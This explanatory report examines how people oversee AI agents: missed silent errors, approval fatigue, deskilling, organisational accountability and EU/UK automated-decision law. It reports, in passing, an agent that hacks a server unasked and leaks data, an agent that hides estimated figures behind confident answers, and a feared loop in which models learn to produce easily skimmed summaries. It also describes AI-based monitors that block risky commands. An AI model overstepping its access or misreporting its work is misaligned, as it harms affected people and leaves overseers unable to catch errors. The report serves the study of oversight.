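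Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness, because nobody can follow everything an agent does. Developers also took fewer shortcuts when the stakes were higher. One let agents "run wild" on prototypes, while another read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, because colleagues would ask how it worked. The interviews do not show how many errors developers missed by using each shortcut. The tasks were also small, and review probably becomes harder as developers give agents longer ones.

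### Clearer records of an agent's work

If reviewers miss errors because logs are long and confusing, a better display might help them catch more. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested this in three studies of 12 people each, using an agent that looks things up online and fills in forms. These tasks are closer to office work than programming is, but all the participants worked for a large technology company.

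The first study used the agent's ordinary log. Participants asked the agent how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common cause, in six attempts, was that the agent could not find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

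The researchers then designed three kinds of summary for finished tasks: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. The tasks differed for each design, so this is only a rough comparison.

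People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. That might be why the flowchart, which showed little except the process, did worst. The refund agent's process would look just as reasonable if it used last year's policy.

For the final study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full log, so a reviewer could click a requirement and see the evidence for it. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with the ordinary log and four with the new display. Half of the agent's answers were wrong.

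Accuracy was 73% with the ordinary log and 77% with the new display, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the gain came entirely from rejecting two fewer right answers with the new one. Participants who caught an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the ordinary log.

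The new display also made people more confident when they were wrong. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the ordinary log. The display's green ticks may be one cause, because they marked a requirement as complete whenever the agent's log did, even if the log was wrong. A study of 12 people could easily miss a modest improvement, and participants could use a browser to redo the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the display and the log. But the retailer should not assume that a tidier summary will help its staff catch more bad refunds.

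### Approval fatigue

Requiring approval before an agent acts is supposed to make a person consider each step. But people who have to approve many actions can stop reading the requests, which researchers call approval fatigue. Gomes and McPeak describe this problem at Cursor, which makes a coding tool, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, and Anthropic has observed it too. Both companies have a great deal of data, but they also have a commercial interest in the problem because they offer ways to reduce the number of requests.

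According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. This rate alone does not show that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of the requests if 97% of the requested actions were harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents, so they do object to some of what it proposes, though plans may give them more to disagree with.

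Anthropic also reports a more direct test, in which a research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew it was a study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. This fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who got through that many requests may have been approving them quickly from the start. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk in the test environment, and might have been more careful with their employer's customer database.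 However, the danger here was easy to see, unlike a mispriced bundle.

Anthropic cited these results when it changed how Claude Code works. Until August 2026, the agent asked for approval by default before each change. Many users had already stopped approving individual actions, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. New sessions on most individual and team plans now start in a mode where another AI system checks each action and blocks the risky ones. Anthropic reports that this system stopped 89% of the commands in the experiment, but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

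### Do people become better supervisors with experience?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents as they are now designed makes people worse at supervision ("oversight degrades the overseer"). An agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can examine them, so its user starts to skim. The user also does less of the underlying work, and gradually loses the skill to judge it and a sense of what is going on. This makes the next error harder to notice. As agents become more reliable, people get even less practice, and the remaining errors tend to be unusual ones that people are least prepared for.

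Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate models using people's reactions. If a tired user approves a plan after a glance, the developer may record a success, and later models may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim. Users would then scrutinise them even less. The mechanism is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues did not measure it in any deployed agent.

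Anthropic is more optimistic about experienced users. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people used Claude Code from late 2025 to early 2026, before the change of default. People with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% among those with about 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, usually less than a minute.

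Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. It argues that people need to be in a position to monitor and intervene effectively, and that requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

The usage data show that experienced users remain active, but not that they catch more mistakes. Anthropic classified 32% of interruptions as providing missing technical context or corrections, and 17% as responses to an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users who approve everything automatically can only step in during a run by interrupting, so they might interrupt more often without being more attentive. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. It would need to count the errors these users missed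 to show that they supervise better.

When Anthropic's staff used the agent, its success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This suggests people can intervene less and still get better results, although the agent was improving over those months and Anthropic used Claude to judge which tasks had succeeded.

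*SWE-chat* (2026) independently checks Anthropic's findings using coding sessions from real users. In Claude Code sessions, people interrupted the agent in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns and more often corrected it after it had finished. The agent asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, whereas Anthropic had found that it asked questions more often than people interrupted it. Given this conflict, users should be careful about relying on the agent to flag its own uncertainty. People who left all the coding to the agent still corrected it regularly, but their code introduced security weaknesses at about 3.8 times the rate of code written by people alone, so they evidently missed many errors.

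Some products also make monitoring difficult. Staufer and colleagues found that two browser agents, Perplexity's Comet and one from Browser Use, gave users no way to take part during a task. Most of the 30 agents they studied let users stop a run, but some lacked finer controls. An experienced user who spots a bad step in one of those can do little except stop the whole run.

Mitchell and colleagues agree with Anthropic that endless approval requests cause inattention and that developers should make agents easier to follow and interrupt. But Anthropic suggests that people who supervise agents for a long time may develop better instincts for when to intervene, while Mitchell and colleagues expect their judgement to weaken.

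In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people who often used agents caught about as many silent errors as people who did not, which gives little support to either prediction. The experiment had only 36 participants, so it could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, whereas the user of an agent must authorise its actions while following a plan with many steps. Participants in the experiment improved between the two rounds, which suggests that people can adapt to some extent, but they learned within the hour which errors they had missed. The retailer's supervisor gets no such report on silent errors and may take the lack of complaints as proof that the reviews are working.

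### Loss of skill

Supervisors who stop doing the work themselves may eventually lose the ability to check it. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies linking AI use to weaker critical thinking and fading skills. In one, people who wrote essays with a language model showed less connectivity between brain regions. Mitchell and colleagues call this initial evidence, and it does not show that a clerk who supervises an agent for two years becomes worse at pricing refunds.

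Other evidence comes from people's own accounts. Before their main experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, one of whom said their coding skills were getting "rusty" because AI now wrote everything. Developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study struggled to change code that agents had written, but this may only be because the code was unfamiliar, as a colleague's code might be. None of these studies followed the same supervisors for months to see whether they caught fewer errors over time.

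The concern is still reasonable, because skill made a large difference in the experiment and Bainbridge's operators needed regular practice to keep their skills. It may apply most to new staff. An experienced clerk who has split the price of hundreds of bundles may sense that £42 is too much for the kettle, but to a clerk who joined after the agent and has never had to do this, £42 looks as plausible as £35. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who learn a job with an agent might never develop the expertise needed to supervise it. Experts have a similar problem just outside their own field, like the developer who reviewed a feature in an unfamiliar language.

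### Case handling, finance and personnel work

Software is unusually easy to supervise because, as Anthropic points out, people can run code, test it and compare versions before releasing it. In law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's work may take much more effort, and in some fields it requires as much expertise as doing the work. Anthropic therefore thinks the shift from approving to monitoring could be slower or take a different form outside software. It has little evidence on other fields, because software engineering accounted for nearly half of the agent actions it examined across its customers' systems, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent.

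**Case handling**, such as settling refunds or benefit claims, has an advantage over programming because written rules often determine the right answer and experienced staff know them well. A reviewer can work out the price of the kettle independently, which is the kind of targeted test that exposed errors in the experiment, rather than make a general check by reading the agent's courteous email and looking over its steps. But caseworkers seldom have time for the targeted test. Participants who caught a silent error spent almost 11 minutes on one short function, while the retailer's staff have about three minutes for each refund.

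The aquarium task is probably the closest of these experiments to casework. The agent had to gather facts from several pages and apply them to one family's circumstances. When a fact was missing, it used an estimate, and half of the people affected did not notice. A benefits agent could cause much more harm by estimating a claimant's missing income figure in the same way.

**Finance** has automatic checks that resemble software tests. Accounts must balance and payments must match invoices, which catches many duplicates and missing entries. But if an agent refunds £60 instead of £35, the ledger still balances, because it correctly records what the retailer paid. Finance staff who treat a balanced ledger as proof that the agent's work is correct would be making the same mistake as programmers who treat passed tests that way.

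Banks and insurers also rely heavily on approvals. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if people approve an agent's actions as a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the firm's policy gives it. On Feng and colleagues' scale, a payment agent that the firm classifies as level 4 would in effect be working at level 5. To look for signs of this, the firm could measure how long approvals take and how often staff reject or edit a proposal. A low rejection rate would be ambiguous, as it is for Claude Code, because the agent might be right nearly every time.

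Personnel work is likely to be the hardest to supervise. Suppose an agent reads 300 applications and recommends ten people for interview. The recruiter can't run a test to check the list, and two good recruiters might choose different people. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people's idea of a correct result was often personal and changed as they saw what the agent produced. A recruiter who sees the agent's ranking first could easily anchor on it and start judging applicants by the agent's standards. The agent can also list its criteria and quote the CV to support each score, giving the recruiter the same impression of a reasonable process that led participants to accept wrong answers.

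Recruiters do have more reason to be careful than participants in an experiment, and they know things about the job that the agent does not. But no study described here tested recruiters or caseworkers, so this evidence does not show what share of errors they would catch. They would also get less feedback than programmers do. Bad code may eventually crash, but a recruiter never sees how well a wrongly rejected applicant would have done the job.

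## Who answers for an agent's decision inside an organisation?

When a reviewer misses a wrong decision, somebody still has to explain it and put it right. Several people usually had a part in the decision, and managers disagree about which of them should answer for it.

### One refused refund

Suppose a customer uses a gift card to buy a £45 lamp, which arrives broken. The retailer's central agent looks up the order, finds no card payment to reverse, concludes that she paid nothing and refuses her claim. Five parties contributed to the mistake.

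| Who | Their part in the refusal | What they knew |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor | Tested the agent on card payments but not gift cards | Its own test results, but little about this retailer's customers |
| The IT department | Gave the agent access to card payments but not to the gift-card records | Which systems the agent could open, but not which ones a refund requires |
| The customer-service manager | Told the agent to settle every request within an hour without involving staff | The refund policy and the number of closed cases, but not the reasons for refusals |
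| The clerk | Approves refunds above £200, so never saw this case | That gift cards count as payment |
| The executive | Signed off the programme after a trial with hardly any gift-card orders | The forecast savings and the trial's overall error rate |

None of them decided to turn away customers who pay by gift card. The IT department had a good reason to limit the agent's access, because too much access is also dangerous. Baylor University's *Governing Agentic AI* warns against letting an agent inherit access to everything its owner can see, or keep its access after the task ends.

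Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, a term the political theorist Dennis Thompson introduced in 1980 when writing about public officials. When many people contribute to a harmful outcome, it can be hard to find anyone whose contribution justifies holding them responsible for the whole. Sometimes each person was slightly careless. In other cases everyone did their job properly, but nobody was assigned a necessary task, such as checking that the agent could open every record a refund might need.

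More parties are involved when an agent makes the decision. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* lists the model's developer, the makers of the surrounding tools, the platform, the cloud host, the business using the agent and the individual user, each of which controls only part of the system. It also retells an example from a Singapore working group's discussion paper of May 2026, in which a user tells her agent to sign her up for a class at midnight. The server that holds her data is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks it without being told to and leaks other people's personal information.

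Business leaders disagree about who is responsible when an AI makes a serious error. The Wharton School surveyed more than 1,000 of them for *The Adaptive Advantage*, a report it published in October 2026. According to Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?*, about a quarter would hold the employee using the AI responsible, another quarter that employee's manager, and a similar share the company's risk team. Around 10% chose the vendor, and about as many were unsure.

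Some of this disagreement is reasonable, because the right answer depends on the error. An employee who types the wrong refund limit is in a different position from one whose agent changed after an overnight update. But Jeremy Korst, a co-author of the Wharton report, told Bloomberg that when he asks senior leaders who is responsible, they most often say they have never thought about it, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*.

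Staff notice the gap when something goes wrong. In a 2025 survey of 2,025 knowledge workers in the United States and Britain by the software company Asana, a third didn't know whom to contact about a problem with AI, according to ITPro's *How the rise of the AI 'agent boss' is reshaping accountability*. At the retailer, the clerk handling the lamp complaint might refund the £45 by hand and tell nobody, because she doesn't know who could fix the agent.

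### The moral crumple zone

When many people contribute to a decision, they can all escape responsibility, but sometimes one person takes all the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, examined several well-known accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage of them. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator protects the technology by absorbing the blame, even though the operator had little control over what it did.

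One of the accidents was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel indicated only that the system had sent the command to close it. The operators believed the valve was shut and cut back the emergency cooling water. Another was the loss of an Air France flight in 2009, when ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to fly the aircraft themselves with confusing readings. People made mistakes in both cases, but the design of the system made those mistakes much more likely.

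The same can happen at the retailer if it tries to fix the gift-card problem by having a clerk confirm every refusal. She gets 20 cases an hour, each with a summary that reads "no payment found". She cannot open the gift-card records either, so she confirms the refusals. When customers complain publicly, the retailer can truthfully announce that a member of staff approved each refusal. If it then disciplines her, the next clerk will confirm the same kind of refusals.

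Leeron Walter, a vice-president at Teramind, told Bloomberg about an employee at a large American retailer who used AI to automate customer emails. Entrepreneur reports that a mistake in the instructions led the system to wrongly email over 18,000 people about refunds and cancellations in less than six hours. Walter did not name the retailer, and Teramind sells software for monitoring employees, so it has an interest in stories about their mistakes.

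If the story is accurate, the employee deserves part of the blame for the instructions. But the system sent more than 50 messages a minute on average, and the employee probably didn't decide alone that an untested automation could write to customers at that speed. If the company had blamed only the employee, it would have had no reason to add a limit or require a test batch. Elish's idea is most useful for asking whether the nearest person's share of the blame matches their share of the control.

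### When it is fair to hold someone accountable

Blaming a person for an agent's decision is fair if they knew enough to recognise the problem and had the authority and time to intervene. The clerk who confirms refusals has some authority but lacks the knowledge and time. The manager has authority over the agent's instructions and plenty of time, but may not know that gift-card claims are failing.

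Knowledge has to include what a person should have found out. Otherwise the safest course for an executive would be to ask no questions. Ignorance is a poor excuse for an executive who turned down a proposal to review a sample of refusals.

Blame is also only one part of accountability. Even if the head of customer service could not have known about the refusals, the retailer can fairly expect her to explain them and repay the customers, because that is her job. It would need much stronger grounds to dismiss her for them.

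When a person lacks one of the conditions, it makes sense to ask who could have supplied it. The clerk lacks time because the manager set a target of 20 cases an hour, and she lacks the gift-card records because the IT department blocked her access to them. The people who could have supplied what was missing usually have more power over the system than the person who made the last click.

Donna Wilczek of the finance-software company Basware takes a similar view in ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*. She argues that an executive who approves an agent's role is responsible for that design, while an employee who reviews one exception is responsible only for the decision they are actually able to make. ITPro adds that every important AI workflow needs a named owner with the authority to change or suspend it. These are practitioners' opinions rather than findings, but they apply well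 to the clerk's case. By ITPro's standard, an owner who must ask three other departments before stopping the agent would not have enough authority.

The vendor's responsibility is harder to settle, because the vendor knows the most about how the agent works but the least about the retailer's customers. Jerry Caviston of the data company Archive360 told ITPro that a provider may share responsibility for a defect, but that the organisation deploying the agent must take responsibility for how it uses the agent. Some vendors try to shift more of the responsibility to the customer. The law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a major provider whose updated terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Whether such a term is enforceable is a legal question, but inside the retailer it means that the head of customer service must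 answer for an agent whose tests she has never seen, which puts her in much the same position as the clerk.

### How the answer changes with deployment level

At team level, the manager who chose the agent often meets all three conditions. Accountability is weakest where the team's work affects other people's work. If the agent's refunds leave the accounts out of balance, the finance staff who find the problem have no authority over the agent.

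An organisation-level agent is more likely to have a formal owner, but that owner is further from the cases the agent decides and may depend on other people to stop the agent and report wrong refusals. The retailer can arrange this in advance because it knows the agent exists.

The hardest case is a tool-level agent that nobody chose to deploy. Suppose the vendor of the help-desk program adds a refund feature in an update and turns it on for all its clients. The feature rejects the claim for the lamp, and the retailer goes through the same list of people. The IT department granted no new access, because the agent runs under the clerk's login. The manager never gave it a goal. The clerk didn't switch it on and may think it is a new kind of template. The executive signed the contract three years ago, when the program only sorted emails. Each of them has a good excuse, and the vendor doesn't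 know about the customer.

This can happen without anyone breaking a rule. *The AI Security Gap* (2026), from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists, points out that employees can bring AI risk into an organisation that has no formal AI programme by using AI tools embedded in other software. BCG's *What Happens When AI Stops Asking Permission* (2025) describes a related problem with agents that an organisation already knows about. After an agent succeeds at a narrow job, its owners may give it more autonomy or new capabilities without a comprehensive review. For example, a feature that used to draft refund emails might start paying the refunds too, under the same contract.

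The retailer could deal with this by assigning accountability for each process instead of each program. The head of customer service would answer for every refund decision, whether a clerk, a script or an unexpected feature made it. Whoever manages the help-desk contract would be responsible for checking what each update adds. This takes a lot of work because a company may use hundreds of programs, and someone still has to tell the head of customer service that the feature exists.

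If a clerk turned on the feature herself, she bears more responsibility, because she knew about it and could have turned it off. But the retailer should be careful about punishing her, since that would give other clerks with private agents a strong reason to hide them.

### What audit and security professionals report

ISACA (2026) ran the largest recent poll on these questions, surveying more than 3,400 people working in IT audit, governance, cybersecurity, privacy and emerging technology. The table combines the results it released in March and May. Some rows add up to less than 100% because the table leaves out answers for which ISACA gave no figure.

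| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Who is ultimately responsible if an AI system causes harm or serious error | Board or executives 28%, head of IT or technology 18%, head of information security 13%, don't know 20% |
| How people oversee AI's actions | Approve most before execution 36%, review selected decisions or patterns afterwards 26%, step in only when alerted 11%, don't know 20% |
| How quickly the organisation could halt an AI system in a security incident | Within 60 minutes 32%, longer 7%, don't know 56% |
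| Confidence that the organisation could investigate a serious incident and explain it to leaders or regulators | Completely or fairly confident 43%, low or no confidence 27% |
| Whether staff must disclose AI's part in their work | Required and enforced 18%, required but not consistently enforced 20%, no requirement 32% |
| A documented process for shutting down or overriding AI | Documented and regularly tested 12%, don't know whether one exists 39% |
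| AI policy | Formal and comprehensive 38%, limited 30%, none 25% |

The share of organisations with a comprehensive policy rose from 28% in 2025, and the share that train all employees on AI rose from 22% to 33%. In ISACA's May release, *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), only 38% of respondents were confident that their board understands AI risks and acts on them. Yet when asked who is responsible, respondents most often named the board and executives.

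The poll covers "AI systems" in general rather than agents specifically, so it includes both systems that flag unusual payments and systems that make payments, although a slow shutdown matters much more for the second kind. The high share of "don't know" answers is also ambiguous, because a privacy specialist may not know how quickly the retailer could halt its refund agent even if an IT administrator could do it in seconds. The result shows that many people with a professional interest in the answer don't know it, but not that 56% of organisations would be slow.

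ISACA sometimes claims more than its figures support. In its March release, it states that much of AI's activity appears to happen without human oversight, because only 36% of respondents said people approve most AI actions before they happen. But another 26% reported review afterwards and 11% reported intervention after an alert, so at least 73% described some form of oversight. ISACA trains and certifies people in AI audit, security and risk, and advertises these courses in the same releases, so it benefits when organisations seem unprepared.

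Answers also differ by region. ISACA reported separately that 38% of 681 European respondents in February named the board or an executive as accountable. In Oceania, half did, according to KBI.Media's *AI Adoption Outpaces Governance and ROI, ISACA Research Find* (2026). In Europe, 20% did not know who was accountable, the same share as worldwide. Europeans were slightly more likely than respondents worldwide to report approval before most actions (40%) and slightly less likely to know how fast they could halt a system (59% did not know).

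The Wharton survey is more reassuring about human approval. Báo Hà Tĩnh reports that 48% of managers let AI carry out work subject to a person's approval, 35% use it only for suggestions or drafts, and 17% let it act autonomously with monitoring or spot checks. These answers add up to 100%, so the survey apparently had no "don't know" option. Managers may also be describing the rule they set rather than how people apply it, which auditors are more likely to have seen.

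Respondents to the two surveys also named different people. ISACA's mostly named senior leaders, whereas Wharton's mostly named the user, the user's manager or the risk team. This may be partly due to the answer options, since neither survey's published results include the other's most common answers. The disagreement could still cause trouble in a company, where an auditor may report that the board is responsible for the gift-card refusals while the manager is already questioning the clerk.

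### Do agents need a new kind of management?

Some researchers and consultants think the confusion arises because companies manage agents with methods designed for something else. Ransbotham, Kiron and colleagues argue in *The Emerging Agentic Enterprise* (published by MIT Sloan Management Review and BCG) that traditional management frameworks will no longer work, because an agent is both a tool and a worker. They say companies must treat agents as workers to get their full benefit. McKinsey's *Accountability by design in the agentic organization* similarly contrasts agents with older business software that ran in the background, and finds that agents often feel more like team members than tools.

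This view has some merit. A manager can expect an ordinary tool to work tomorrow as it does today, and can ask a clerk why she refused a claim, teach her about gift cards and expect her to remember. The manager cannot rely on the refund agent in either of these ways. It can treat two similar claims differently, its explanation may not match what drove the decision, and its vendor can replace the model overnight.

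Agents' work can also grow faster than people's capacity to supervise it. *The age of co-intelligence* (2026), a report by the consultancy Accenture and Wharton, recommends that leaders combine people, software agents and robots in one workforce, but says that accountability must remain human. The headline of Lichtenberg's Fortune article on the report, *'Intelligence may be scalable, but accountability is not'* (2026), refers to this problem. The retailer can raise its agent's caseload from 1,000 requests a day to 10,000 by paying for more computing, but the head of customer service cannot read ten times as many complaints.

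The opposing view is that organisations can already assign responsibility for an agent's decisions. Chris Dimitriadis, ISACA's chief global strategy officer, argues in the association's European release that the tools to govern AI responsibly already exist. He lists risk management, preventive controls, detection, incident response and recovery, all ordinary parts of computer security. A company that uses an agent to handle refunds can keep the same person responsible for them as before. If it says instead that agents require a new theory of management, everyone has an excuse to avoid responsibility until that theory is developed.

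Talking about agents as workers may give people another excuse to avoid responsibility. A manager in a study led by Emma Wiles of Boston University asked about an agent, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" SUCCESS's *Why Treating AI Like an Employee Backfires at Work* (2026) reports the researchers' reply that the people who deployed Kevin are responsible.

Wiles and colleagues at BCG also ran an experiment on this. They surveyed 1,261 HR and finance managers, 23% of whom said their company listed AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts. Of the 1,261 managers, 857 then spent 20 minutes checking five business documents with planted errors, and 813 of them passed an attention check. Everyone checked the same documents, but the researchers told some managers that an AI tool had produced them, others that an "AI employee" called ALEX-3 had, and the rest that a human employee called Alex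 had.

Across all 813 managers, labelling documents as the work of an AI employee rather than an AI tool made no statistically significant difference to how many errors they found, according to HeadTopics' *「AI社員」が作った資料、人の書類よりチェックが甘くなる？*. The label made a difference only among managers whose companies already put agents on their organisation charts. They found 17% fewer errors when the documents came from the AI employee. They also asked more often for somebody else to check the work. The researchers call this the "hot potato effect".

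According to Wiles, these managers did not think it was their job to catch the AI employee's errors. Infobae's *Apenas empezamos a comprender los riesgos del uso de la IA* (2026) reports that they could blame the technical team or the executives who had wanted AI employees. In the lamp case, such a manager would see an odd refusal and assume that IT was dealing with it.

The result only modestly supports the sceptics. If about 23% of the 813 worked at companies with agents on their charts, the key comparison involves roughly 125 people. Those companies also chose to list agents, and may differ in other ways. They may, for example, have a second team that checks AI's work, which would make it sensible to pass a document on.

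The two sides disagree more about what to call their approach than about what to do. Telang, Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *To Scale AI Agents Successfully, Think of Them Like Team Members*, want companies to treat agents that issue refunds or update records like digital employees, giving each a defined identity, limited authority, trusted sources of information and clear controls. Most of these measures would fit on Dimitriadis's list. The important difference is whether the agent has a place in the chain of responsibility. An employee can lose pay, a promotion or a job over a bad decision, but an agent can't bear any consequence, so nobody is held responsible if the chain ends with the agent.

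Existing lines of responsibility are therefore a good way to decide who answers for an agent's decisions, but they do not give that person the means to oversee the agent. The head of customer service needs things she never needed with clerks, such as a warning when the vendor changes the model, a regular sample of the agent's refusals and a way to stop the agent herself.

The retailer can record the agent in its inventory, with her name beside it, and doesn't need to put it on the organisation chart. According to SUCCESS, Wiles's team found no evidence that naming agents or putting them on the chart helped people use them better.

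## What does the law require when an agent makes or shapes a decision about people?

The head of customer service has to answer for the refund agent inside the retailer because her name is beside it in the inventory. That listing doesn't entitle the customer with the broken lamp to an explanation or a second opinion. The customer can still use ordinary consumer law, which obliges a shop to put right faulty goods however it handled her complaint. But most laws on automated decisions cover only those that seriously affect someone's life, and losing £45 seldom does.

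Hiring is different. Suppose the retailer uses an agent to find a warehouse supervisor. The agent searches a professional networking site for candidates, ranks them along with the 300 people who applied, sends the best ones a few questions, and books interviews. A recruiter approves ten candidates before the agent contacts anyone. Whether her approval makes this a human decision depends on the country and on which of the agent's steps counts as the decision.

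### "Solely automated" in EU law

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person give their side, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

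The word "solely" leaves a gap. A lender could have software score every applicant, tell a clerk to refuse everyone with a low score, and say that the clerk decided. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar argument in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After a lender refused one applicant, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms and argued that its clients made the decisions.

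The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not have got an explanation from anyone, because the lender didn't know how the score worked and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it.

By the same reasoning, the hiring agent's ranking could count as the decision, even though a recruiter approves the list. The court did not specify how strongly a person must rely on a score. A recruiter who never looks below tenth place almost certainly relies on it strongly enough, while one who reads all 300 applications and often disagrees with the ranking probably doesn't. Cases between these two are less clear, and the ruling was about credit rather than hiring.

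A second case, which the court decided in February 2025, concerned a mobile phone contract costing only €10 a month. An Austrian customer could not get the contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a mathematical formula alone would not be enough.

### Meaningful human involvement in the UK

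Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and Parliament rewrote Article 22 of it in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The new rules apply to decisions from 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. They lift a general ban, so an organisation may now make most significant decisions automatically, but it must tell people about them and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

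Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. A significant decision that uses such data can be solely automated only with explicit consent, or where a contract or law requires it and there is a substantial public interest. A hiring agent could break this rule by accident. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* warns that agents may infer sensitive information even when their task doesn't involve it. For example, an agent might take a two-year gap in a CV as a sign of illness and mark the candidate down.

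Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act doesn't define those words, but it requires anyone applying them to consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts. Under the much weaker test for the intelligence services, a decision is not solely automated if a person had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. A recruiter who has a "reject" button but never uses it might meet that test, but probably not the general one.

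The fullest account of the general test is draft guidance from March 2026, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). ADM stands for automated decision-making. The person involved should:

- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
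- take account of the data and factors behind the decision.

Under this guidance, an agent's decision about a person counts as a human decision only if someone really considers the case and approves the decision before it takes effect. This should happen for every such decision. Spot checks, including reviews of a sample afterwards, are not enough because some decisions would go unchecked. Designing the system doesn't count either, since that happens long before anyone applies, so the caps and instructions that a retailer sets in advance don't make the agent's decisions human ones.

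The ICO also distinguishes making a decision from applying a fixed rule. If a shop chooses which payment cards to accept and its software rejects the others, the shop made the decision, but software that evaluates a tenant's rental history and behaviour to predict whether they are a risk is making a decision itself. By that standard, a filter that removes applicants without a forklift licence applies the retailer's rule, while an agent that reads 300 CVs and works out for itself who seems "reliable" makes a judgement about each applicant.

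The refund agent might sometimes come under these rules too. The ICO lists a person's financial circumstances among the things to consider, and an effect that is trivial for most people can be serious for some. The ICO advises organisations to apply the safeguards to everyone unless they can confidently identify who would be seriously affected. This matters little for refunds on kettles, but it could matter for a shop that sells £1,500 cookers to people on low incomes.

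### Which step is the decision?

Each of the hiring agent's four steps can end a candidate's chances, so putting a person at only one of them would leave the others without human oversight.

| Step | How it can decide the outcome | What a person would have to see |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The agent looks only for people with "supervisor" in their job title | Which search terms it chose, and who else they might have found |
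| Ranking | It places 290 of the 300 applicants outside the top ten | The applications it ranked low, not just the ten |
| Writing to candidates | It reads "I'd prefer not to work Sundays" as a refusal and closes the application | The candidate's own words, before the agent closes the file |
| Booking interviews | It offers two slots in the next 48 hours and treats anyone who can't attend as withdrawn | Who dropped out, and why |

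The recruiter approves the list after the ranking and before the emails go out. She may well make a real decision about the ten people on it, since she reads their applications and can remove any of them, but she makes no decision about the other 290 because the agent never shows them to her. Refund approvals had the same gap because they never covered refusals. If the agent later drops one of the ten over a misunderstanding about Sundays, that candidate loses the job through an automated decision despite the earlier human review.

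In October 2026 the ICO reached a similar view about agents in general. Its call for evidence asked companies how they apply data protection law to agents. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) explains that the ICO expects organisations to assess the whole workflow, because several of an agent's decisions can together have a significant effect. A person who steps in once, while the agent makes all the other choices, may not count as meaningfully involved. The ICO also recommends involving people at critical moments and keeping logs that let the organisation reconstruct what happened. This is harder than adding an approval button, because someone must first identify those moments, and an agent that chooses its own steps may create new ones.

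Genuine review of all 300 applications, at five minutes each, would also take the recruiter 25 hours, compared with 50 minutes for the ten. Few employers would buy a hiring agent and then have a recruiter spend that long on review.

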